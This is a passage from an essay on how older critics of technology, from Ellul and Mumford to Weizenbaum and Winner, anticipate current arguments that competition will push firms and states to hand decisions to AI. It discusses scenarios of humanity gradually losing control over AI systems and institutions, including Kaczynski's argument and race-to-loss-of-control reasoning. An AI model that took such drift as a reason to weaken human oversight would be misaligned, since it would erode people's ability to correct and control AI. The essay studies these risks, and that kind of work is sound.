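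A fairer sample would start with proposed bans, listed before anyone knew their outcomes. Delegates to the Hague peace conference of 1899, for example, agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. When the second conference proposed renewing it in 1907, Germany, France and Russia were among the powers that would not sign. In 1911, Italian airmen bombed Ottoman positions in Libya.

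## How the critique reached writers on computers and AI

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told his colleagues that each of them could and must decide what to build. The article cites Mumford, and the letters between the two men make this one of the best-documented links between the critics of technology and the people who built computers. Another link connects Ellul to the technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy through the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski. Other writers on computers made similar arguments, but that alone does not show that they had read the critics.

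### Weizenbaum and Mumford

Between 1964 and 1966 Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. If a woman typed that her mother took care of her, the program asked who else in her family took care of her. Weizenbaum considered this a parody. But some psychiatrists hoped that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour, and his own secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He described these reactions in the introduction to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976).

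Weizenbaum's introduction lists Mumford and Ellul among six writers who had worried about the "unfettered march of science and technology". The mention of Ellul shows little more than that Weizenbaum knew of him. In the 1972 article, Weizenbaum also blames "technique itself" for narrowing people's thinking, which sounds like Ellul, but he gives a reference only for Mumford.

Mumford's influence on Weizenbaum is much clearer. Loeb (2021), in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, quotes letters Weizenbaum wrote to Mumford between 1972 and 1984. Mumford read the whole manuscript of Weizenbaum's book and convinced him that it can matter when a scientist repeats what humanists have long said. Weizenbaum also used Mumford's idea that the clock, not the steam engine, was the key machine of the industrial age. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained that Weizenbaum had learned his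 writing style from Mumford, and was puzzled that the complaint pleased Weizenbaum.

Weizenbaum did not get all his views from Mumford. At a symposium in 1965, before ELIZA became famous, he was already saying that computer professionals had to learn to refuse some work. His last chapter, "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason", takes the term "instrumental reason" from Max Horkheimer, a colleague of Marcuse. Mumford's side of the correspondence is lost, so it is hard to tell how much Mumford changed the book.

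Writing on computers also influenced the wider critique of technology. According to Loeb, Ellul later cited Weizenbaum. In the preface to *Autonomous Technology*, Winner thanks Weizenbaum and other MIT colleagues for comments that improved his later drafts. This shows that Weizenbaum knew Winner's argument before the book was published, but not which ideas either man took from the other.

### Decisions that computers should not make

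In 1972 Weizenbaum was most worried about the huge programs that governments and armies used, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers worked on them for years, and by the time the programs came into use, most of the programmers had left and nobody understood the whole. Officials followed rules that no one could state. No one dared to change the programs much, because any large change might stop them working, and too many people depended on them to give them up. Weizenbaum thought that these officials only imagined they were making policy, and that nobody took responsibility for "what the machine says".

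This is close to Ellul's account of the politician and the experts, but Weizenbaum drew a different conclusion. He called the belief that technology decides its own course a "self-fulfilling dream", and he thought it thoroughly immoral for a scientist to argue that somebody else would do the work anyway. This moral judgement does not answer the rivalry argument, because a programmer who refused to work on speech recognition, one of Weizenbaum's examples, could keep a clear conscience and still see another laboratory produce it. Weizenbaum claimed only that the effect of computers was "at least in part" in the programmers' hands.

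Weizenbaum's 1976 book goes further and argues that people should keep some decisions for themselves. In the main passage, which Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some may even be correct. But he argues that computers would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He adds that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom.

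Weizenbaum's arguments about wisdom and about unacceptable bases for decisions are separate. The first would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer, although he doubted that anyone could. The second would apply however capable computers became, but he would still have to explain what is wrong with the basis of a correct decision. He might say that a judge who sends someone to prison should understand, as a fellow human being, what prison is like.

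Weizenbaum's principle could lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose officials wrongly reject 150 out of 1,000 asylum seekers, and a program would wrongly reject 100. Weizenbaum would have to argue that keeping the decision in human hands justifies 50 more wrong rejections. He could reply that an applicant can ask an official for her reasons, but the government could also use the program and have officials hear appeals. His argument is stronger for psychotherapy, because he thought a therapist helps partly by sharing in the patient's experience. If he is right, a program that lacks this experience does not do the same job as a therapist.

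### Computers and existing institutions

Weizenbaum also denied that there had been a computer revolution. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*, he wrote that computers had arrived in time "to entrench and stabilize social and political structures". Without computers, he thought, people might have had to rebuild these structures or let them fail.

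Before Weizenbaum came to MIT, he was on the General Electric team that developed a computer system to keep the Bank of America's deposit accounts. In the early 1950s the bank had so many cheques to process by hand that branches closed early in the afternoon to finish their bookkeeping. Without the computer, it would eventually have needed a vast number of clerks or a different way of handling payments. The computer let it keep growing in much the same form. In a 1985 interview Weizenbaum said that computers had revolutionized banking only on the surface.

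Nobody can know what the bank would have done without computers. It might have charged more for each cheque, since institutions under pressure do not always reform. Still, Weizenbaum noticed that when a new technique solves a problem caused by an old one, somebody has also decided, often without discussion, to keep the institution that had the problem. Ellul's account of self-augmentation tends to obscure this decision.

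Weizenbaum thought such decisions could be irreversible. In *Eliza's World*, Carr (2008) quotes his argument that post-war society could have survived without computers, but came to need them once government and business had reorganized around them. This is nearly the same as Winner's technological imperative, which may have influenced Weizenbaum, since he had read Winner's drafts.

Kevin Kelly, a writer and editor at *Wired*, answered Carr by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout the quotation. It still made sense, and Kelly concluded that, judging by printing and writing, irreversible changes of this kind are a reason to celebrate. He is right that an irreversible commitment can be good. But he chose two inventions that most people are glad to have, and they are weak evidence of how the next one will turn out. An irreversible commitment also deserves more thought beforehand than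 one people can abandon.

In his 1977 lecture *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, the computer scientist Abbe Mowshowitz argued that computer systems turn questions of policy into questions of technique and strengthen the people at the top of an organization. Computers could in principle support very different organizations, so he looked for the cause in the history of bureaucracy and the factory. Habermas and Marcuse had made similar points, but the resemblance doesn't prove that they influenced Mowshowitz, who could have reached his conclusions by studying how managers used computers.

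### From Ellul to Bill Joy

Kaczynski, a former mathematician, killed three people and injured more than twenty with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts that in 1995 he sent a 35,000-word manifesto to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* and threatened to intensify the killings unless it was printed. The FBI recommended printing it, hoping that someone would recognize the author. Members of his family did, which led to his arrest. The manifesto reached a large public because of his threats, whatever the quality of its arguments.

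Kaczynski had corresponded with Ellul, according to Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023). The manifesto does not name Ellul, but the political theorist Sean Fleming has used Kaczynski's papers to trace its main ideas to him, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Ellul's influence is clearest in its claim that modern technology forms a single system that people cannot reform one part at a time. Kaczynski's violence did not come from Ellul, who had written a book against violence. Fleming notes in *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024) that large studies of environmental activism had found only one apparent terrorist with environmental motives, Kaczynski himself.

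One passage of the manifesto concerns intelligent machines. Its argument runs as follows.

1. Computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people can.
2. People let the machines make more and more decisions, because the results are better.
3. The decisions needed to keep society running eventually become too complex for people to make sensibly.
4. Turning the machines off would then be suicidal, so people have to accept whatever the machines decide.

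In this account, nobody deliberately hands power to the machines, and the machines do not seize it. Kaczynski also considered that a small elite might keep control of the machines and no longer need anyone else's work.

The argument combines two of the five explanations of lost choice. People hand over each decision for the sake of efficiency, and the system's further requirements then prevent them from taking the decisions back. Competition plays no part, so the same thing could happen in a single world state. (Kaczynski made competition between organizations central only in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, which he wrote in prison and published in 2016.) The step from better results to complete dependence is the weakest, because people can deliberately keep a skill they seldom need. Airline pilots, for example, practise flying by hand although the autopilot does most of the flying. But such practice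 costs money, and somebody has to insist on it before the skill is lost.

Ellul had dismissed talk of thinking machines, so Kaczynski cannot have taken that part of the argument from him. Weizenbaum's 1972 account of programs that nobody understands or can give up is a closer match, although the similarity alone doesn't show that Kaczynski had read it.

Kurzweil, an American inventor who writes about the future of computing, quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He thought Kaczynski had described real dangers, but answered that too little nature was left, and too many people were alive, for anyone to go back. This is a good reply to the demand that people abandon modern technology, but in making it Kurzweil concedes much of Kaczynski's point, because he accepts that people already depend on the system too heavily to leave it.

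Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage in an advance copy of Kurzweil's book. He quoted it at length in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay that *Wired* published in April 2000. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, also a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but reluctantly saw some merit in the reasoning in the passage. His proposal was much narrower than Kaczynski's. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and he cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent.

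Joy found an argument about competition in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to displace people in a free market much as stronger species displace weaker ones. Joy did not mention Ellul. There is good evidence for every step from Ellul to Joy, but only a single passage about machines reached Joy, without Ellul's name or his theory of technique.

### What recent writers on AI cite

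Critics of computing have often named their predecessors. In *Technopoly*, his 1992 book on the surrender of culture to technology, Postman lists Mumford and Ellul among the writers who had already made this argument. NetFuture's *The Future Does Not Compute* quotes Ellul on how people defer to technical networks until "the system requires it" becomes a sufficient reason. Weizenbaum also still has readers, especially in Germany, where the translation of his book reached its fifteenth edition in 2020 (Sarasin 2022).

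Research on the risks of AI has other sources. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power by machines, a drift like the one Kaczynski described. But in setting out its main claims and explaining why firms would hand decisions to AI, the paper does not cite Ellul, Mumford or Winner. It cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens on social systems, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on technology that replaces workers, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the difficulty of overseeing AI. Kulveit and colleagues may have reached their view independently, but the missing citations are only weak evidence against influence, because the route from Ellul to Joy shows that an argument can lose its original author's name within a few years.

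Allan Dafoe connects the critique to AI more directly. His 2015 article on technological determinism took up the older debate, including Winner's book, and he then became a leading researcher on AI governance. But he answered the critics' question with selection through war and trade, not with Ellul's automatism or Winner's reverse adaptation.

Some recent writers on AI use the critics directly, as Elwell did with Ellul and Brosnahan with Mumford. In his criticism of AI scribes, Brosnahan combines Mumford with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who associates the brain's left hemisphere with narrow, analytic attention. On this reading, the megamachine results when institutions adopt that kind of attention on a large scale. This alters Mumford's theory considerably, because Mumford blamed rulers, and one can ask who the rulers are in a modern hospital. A style of attention belongs to no one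 in particular, so it is harder to tell who gains from it or who could change it.

These writers and Kulveit's group also ask different questions. Brosnahan wants to know what a machine does to the work and attention of the person using it, and Mumford wrote a great deal about that. Kulveit's group needs to explain why a firm would give up human oversight even if its managers valued it. Ellul offers only a few passages on competition between rivals, so economists are a more obvious place to look for that explanation.

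## The argument compared with the case that rivalry forces delegation to AI

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that applies the rivalry argument to delegation, which means handing decisions, and not only tasks, to AI systems. Every system may do exactly what its owner asks, but people still lose influence because firms and governments hand over one decision after another, and those that hold back lose to rivals that delegate.

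### The delegation argument

The argument has five premises.

1. AI systems come to make most decisions faster and more cheaply than people, and often better.
2. Firms and states that keep people in charge of these decisions fall behind rivals that do not.
3. Firms and states therefore delegate, whatever their leaders think of it.
4. Institutions then stop depending on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and lose much of their reason to serve them.
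5. People who have lost this leverage can hardly win it back.

The first premise rests partly on cost. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while an accountant needs years of training. Employers also pay social contributions for their staff and follow safety rules that do not apply to software. Once people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, which makes the machines harder to do without.

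The second premise is less obvious, because human review can save more than it costs. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and having a person check each decision costs 5. The system makes a mistake in 2 of every 100 decisions, each mistake costs the bank 400, and the reviewer catches three quarters of them. Review then saves 6 per decision, so the bank gains by keeping it. If a better system makes only 1 mistake in 100, review saves only 3, and a competitor that drops it can offer cheaper loans. Even at the higher error rate, the bank would drop review if its customers bore half the losses, because review would then save the bank only 3. A law that made the bank pay for all its mistakes would give it a reason to keep review at the higher error rate, but not at the lower one.

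This calculation omits an applicant's chance to argue with a person. Like the price of an injury in the earlier factory example, that chance counts only if somebody decides it should, and a bank with cheaper rivals has a strong reason to leave it out. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, describe another pressure. Automated companies may prefer to deal with one another because it is quicker, so a firm with human managers could lose suppliers as well as time.

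The fourth premise is the most original. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or shop elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that institutions need people, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society whose institutions don't. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, so a government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI companies.

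Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before the oil came. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians are usually afraid to cut their pensions. Established rights can evidently outlast the need that helped create them. But Norway still taxes its workers, and most voters who defend pensions expect to receive one. No country has yet had to preserve its institutions when employers needed hardly anyone.

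One question about the fifth premise is whether people could keep their influence by other means, such as owning shares. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. If the state supported everyone instead, it would gain the economic leverage that its citizens once had over it.

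Delegation alone does not make the loss permanent, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanence as a separate step, because people may keep the right to overrule a system, another way of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A hospital that lets software assign its beds, but still employs a nurse who can do it, has delegated a decision it can take back. Anyone who argues for the fifth premise has to explain why people would give up all these safeguards. Cost is a plausible reason, since keeping a safeguard that nobody has used for ten years looks like a waste of money.

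### A benevolent guardian and a ruthless market

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, also expects people to lose control gradually, but he assumes an AI that acts in their best interests. He argues that at some point it no longer makes sense for people to decide for themselves when the AI would decide better. People then lose skills they have stopped practising, including critical thinking and care for others. He compares the outcome to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot manage alone.

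Two of Krook's assumptions conflict. He holds that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy, and also that it becomes illogical to make one's own decisions if the results are worse. But if autonomy is worth that much, it is logical to accept a worse result to keep it. Krook's case is more convincing if people lose their autonomy gradually. A woman who lets an assistant choose tonight's dinner gives up almost nothing. The same may seem true of each later decision she hands over, until she has forgotten how to make the important ones herself.

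Krook's argument is closer to Ellul's automatism than to the rivalry argument, because it would apply to someone with no competitors. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, by contrast, give competition the main role. In a sentence quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, they write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". They argue that a seemingly beneficial invention may lower human well-being by making unequal kinds of state more competitive. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly to argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed capable workers and willing soldiers. If states drew their strength from machines instead, the competition that once favoured these rights could work against them.

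In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad studied how states adopted technologies over two hundred years and found that adoption was faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. They attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. This is some evidence that rivalry speeds adoption, but calling adoption mandatory is a stronger claim. Rivalry might only lead a state to build railways ten years earlier than it otherwise would have.

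Adopting AI also does not require delegating decisions to it. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI makes up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He thinks the United States and China are competing over whose organizations can adopt it successfully, not over who spends more. An army might do well in this competition with officers who use AI but still make the decisions, provided they can make them in time. Deciding in time is hardest in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed.

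### The premises in Ellul, Mumford and Winner

| Premise | Ellul | Mumford | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines decide better | The best method selects itself, so a machine could do the selecting | Computers let rulers watch everyone | Not his main concern |
| Rivals punish those who hold back | Yes, in a few passages | Planners need an enemy in order to expand | Organizations create part of the danger |
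| People give up decisions without planning the result | Yes, through self-augmentation | Partly, in exchange for goods | Yes, through drift |
| Institutions stop needing people | No, people have to adapt to technique | Partly, since automation replaces people who might disobey | No, large systems still need customers and public support |
| The change is very hard to undo | Yes, though enough people might awaken to the threat | No, people can withdraw and rebuild | Often, but people can learn to do without |

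The arguments are most similar in the third premise. Nobody planned the chain of inventions in Ellul's example of the textile industry or the inequality in Winner's example of the reindeer herders. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues likewise doesn't require anyone to intend harm, only that people and institutions follow their own incentives.

Mumford anticipated one version of their scenario especially well. In what they call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while having less and less say, much as they do when they accept Mumford's "magnificent bribe". But institutions would have no reason to keep offering the bribe if they no longer needed anyone's cooperation. The AI argument is therefore bleaker than Mumford's, in which institutions still need their citizens to cooperate.

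Winner's reverse adaptation also has a counterpart. If legislators rely on AI to write and interpret laws, the laws may come to suit machines, and citizens may need their own AI systems to understand them. Companies can also spend their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising to remove obstacles to it. The power companies Winner describes did something similar when they promoted electrical appliances, but they had to persuade households to want them. In an economy where households earned very little, firms could instead sell mainly to one another and ignore what households wanted.

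The largest disagreement concerns the second premise. Ellul could leave out rivalry and still explain much of technical society by efficiency, cost and public expectations. Kulveit and colleagues also mention other motives, such as a government's wish for administrators who do not take bribes or challenge its authority, but without rivalry they would have trouble explaining why a minister who sees the danger does not keep people in charge. Mumford and Winner's suspicion that organizations exaggerate outside threats therefore damages the delegation argument more than Ellul's. An AI company that says it must automate because its competitors are doing so may be right about them, but it is also defending the course it expects to be most profitable.

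AI makes Ellul's account of choice more literal. To choose between the factory's methods A, B and C, somebody had to decide how much an injury mattered. An AI system can also decide this, based on its instructions or on preferences it acquired in training, and nobody in the factory may notice that a decision was needed. This would make the choice easier to conceal than it was for Habermas's administrators. But an owner can also run the same system with ten different values for an injury and compare the results, whereas most officials would object to redoing the work that many times.

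None of the three critics fully anticipated the fourth premise. Ellul and Winner feared that people would become parts of a system, but those workers can still strike. Mumford came closer when he argued that automation protects rulers from disobedience. A government with automated police would not depend on people like the East German officials who held back in Leipzig in 1989. This is probably the most important difference between the older critique and the AI argument, because even the pharaohs' power was limited by their need for people to obey them, and automation would remove that limit.

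### Faster research at Anthropic

AI research offers a new test of Ellul's self-augmentation, because the industry's products help to improve themselves. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team examined performance data on released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

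Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. On these figures, without that help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

This fits self-augmentation better than the history of computer chips does, because here the earlier results do part of the research. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, and at the lowest estimate there would be little to explain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies.

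Even at the higher figures, people decide to pursue this growth. Anthropic's managers buy the computers and set the goals. They also withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. A company that guards its methods for this reason is thinking about its rivals, so rivalry may explain part of the growth that Ellul would have attributed to technique itself, as it may have among chip makers.

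METR's assessment supports the first premise of the delegation argument better than the third, because it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. An AI system that writes and tests a program takes over a task, but it takes over a decision when it also determines what researchers should try next or whether a new model is safe to use. People at Anthropic and METR were still debating such questions in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the warning came late, which matters if people are to take decisions back before they depend on the system.

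### Competitors who ask for limits

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

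A wait of this length could matter. If a company needed six months to develop each new model and could make no progress during the wait, each model would take eight or nine months, so development would slow by a quarter to a third.

These appeals partly support the second premise. Their supporters want measures that would apply to every leading developer, as one would expect if holding back alone puts a developer at a disadvantage. But the appeals also show that competitors do not have to treat the third premise as final. They can recognize that their situation resembles the two-state example and ask a government to impose the penalty that would let them escape it. Ellul expected technicians to reject outside judgment, but more than a thousand people in the industry asked for help to slow it down.

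They may have selfish reasons. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Winner would have taken this suspicion seriously, since he listed influence over regulators among the ways large organizations protect themselves. A rich company can also pay for assessments that a small one cannot afford. However, the proposed waiting period counts somewhat against the suspicion, because it would delay the company with the strongest model most.

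American law would not bind developers in China, and many people conclude that limits on AI would be too risky for the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries do not have to choose between security and regulation, and cites nuclear power and biotechnology as fields in which regulation supported lasting technological leadership. The nuclear example is doubtful, since critics of American reactor rules blame them for much of the cost of new plants. But to defend regulation, one only needs to show that a country can adopt particular rules without too much risk, not that rules always help it to lead.

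*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an arms race could end with humanity losing control of AI altogether, which is a better reason for restraint. This changes the two-state example, in which a state that adopted alone got 4 and each of two abstaining states got 3. If the adopter had more than a one-in-four chance of losing control and ending with nothing, abstaining would be the better choice as long as the other state also abstained. Each government would then want to abstain and would mainly need assurance that the other would too, so inspection would be much more useful than it was with germ weapons.

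### The models withdrawn in June

The US government had already shown that it could stop a leading AI company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the order and treats such interventions as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

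This is awkward for Ellul, who thought the state had become too dependent on technique to restrain it. The government acted against one of its country's leading companies during a rivalry with China. But the models were unavailable for less than three weeks, so the order provides little evidence about whether a government could sustain such a restriction while rivals moved ahead. Governments also use export controls largely to keep technology from other countries, and a state that restricts AI for that reason is still competing with them.

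The order concerned access to two models, not the delegation of decisions in general. It was also relatively easy to bear because customers could use other systems in the meantime. If hospitals and banks had built their procedures around one model and dismissed the staff who used to do the work, officials would have had to weigh the danger of the model against the harm of switching it off, as they would with a power grid. The fifth premise depends on how many institutions become that dependent on a system before anyone restricts it.

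### Two objections from 2026

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out how societies respond to technology. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. The people in their scenario put up no serious opposition as catastrophe approaches, whereas real people form movements, interpret events differently and sometimes reject what others press on them. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

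Jedlička also thinks people's beliefs about AI could cause upheaval before the technology does. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a social singularity.

This criticism is fair in that any realistic forecast should include opposition. The occupation of the reactor site at Wyhl and the July letter are examples of the feedback Jedlička has in mind. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate against it. They answer that firms would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that countries that gave up the benefits of AI could lose power to those that did not. Differences in how fast countries adopt AI may therefore strengthen the rivalry argument, because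 the fastest adopters would put pressure on the rest. To answer this, Jedlička would need to show that opposition can arise in several rival countries at about the same time, or that the slower countries would lose little.

Evidence could help settle the dispute. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring what share of major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make, and how complex laws are becoming. Jedlička's view would gain support if AI's share of decisions fell in countries with strong protest movements and those countries did not fall behind. If the share rose at much the same rate everywhere, despite protests and new laws, the view of Kulveit and colleagues would look stronger.

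The historian G. Pascal Zachary objects to treating AI as a force from outside society. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), he discusses an October 2025 video in which Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs. Sanders wanted a shorter working week and higher taxes on the rich. Zachary notes that such proposals, like guardrails on a road, help people adapt to AI but leave its direction to others. Most scholars of technology, by contrast, think social groups help shape a technology from the start.

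Zachary adds that a warning can help cause the race it describes. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs and German uranium research. The letter helped lead to the Manhattan Project, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. People who argue today that rivalry makes delegation unavoidable may likewise encourage governments to delegate before a rival does.

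The best reply comes from Winner, whom Zachary quotes with some sympathy. About 25 years ago, Winner complained that scholars who emphasize social shaping are good at reconstructing past choices but of little help with present ones. Engineers and investors chose to build AI, but a small firm whose competitors have automated had no part in those choices and still has to respond to them. For that firm, AI is an outside pressure. Kulveit and colleagues can therefore accept most of Zachary's objection, since they attribute the pressure to other people's incentives and not to a will of the technology's own. His point about warnings is harder for them to answer, because their argument gives a reason to automate quickly to any reader who accepts the first three premises but doubts that anyone will agree on limits.
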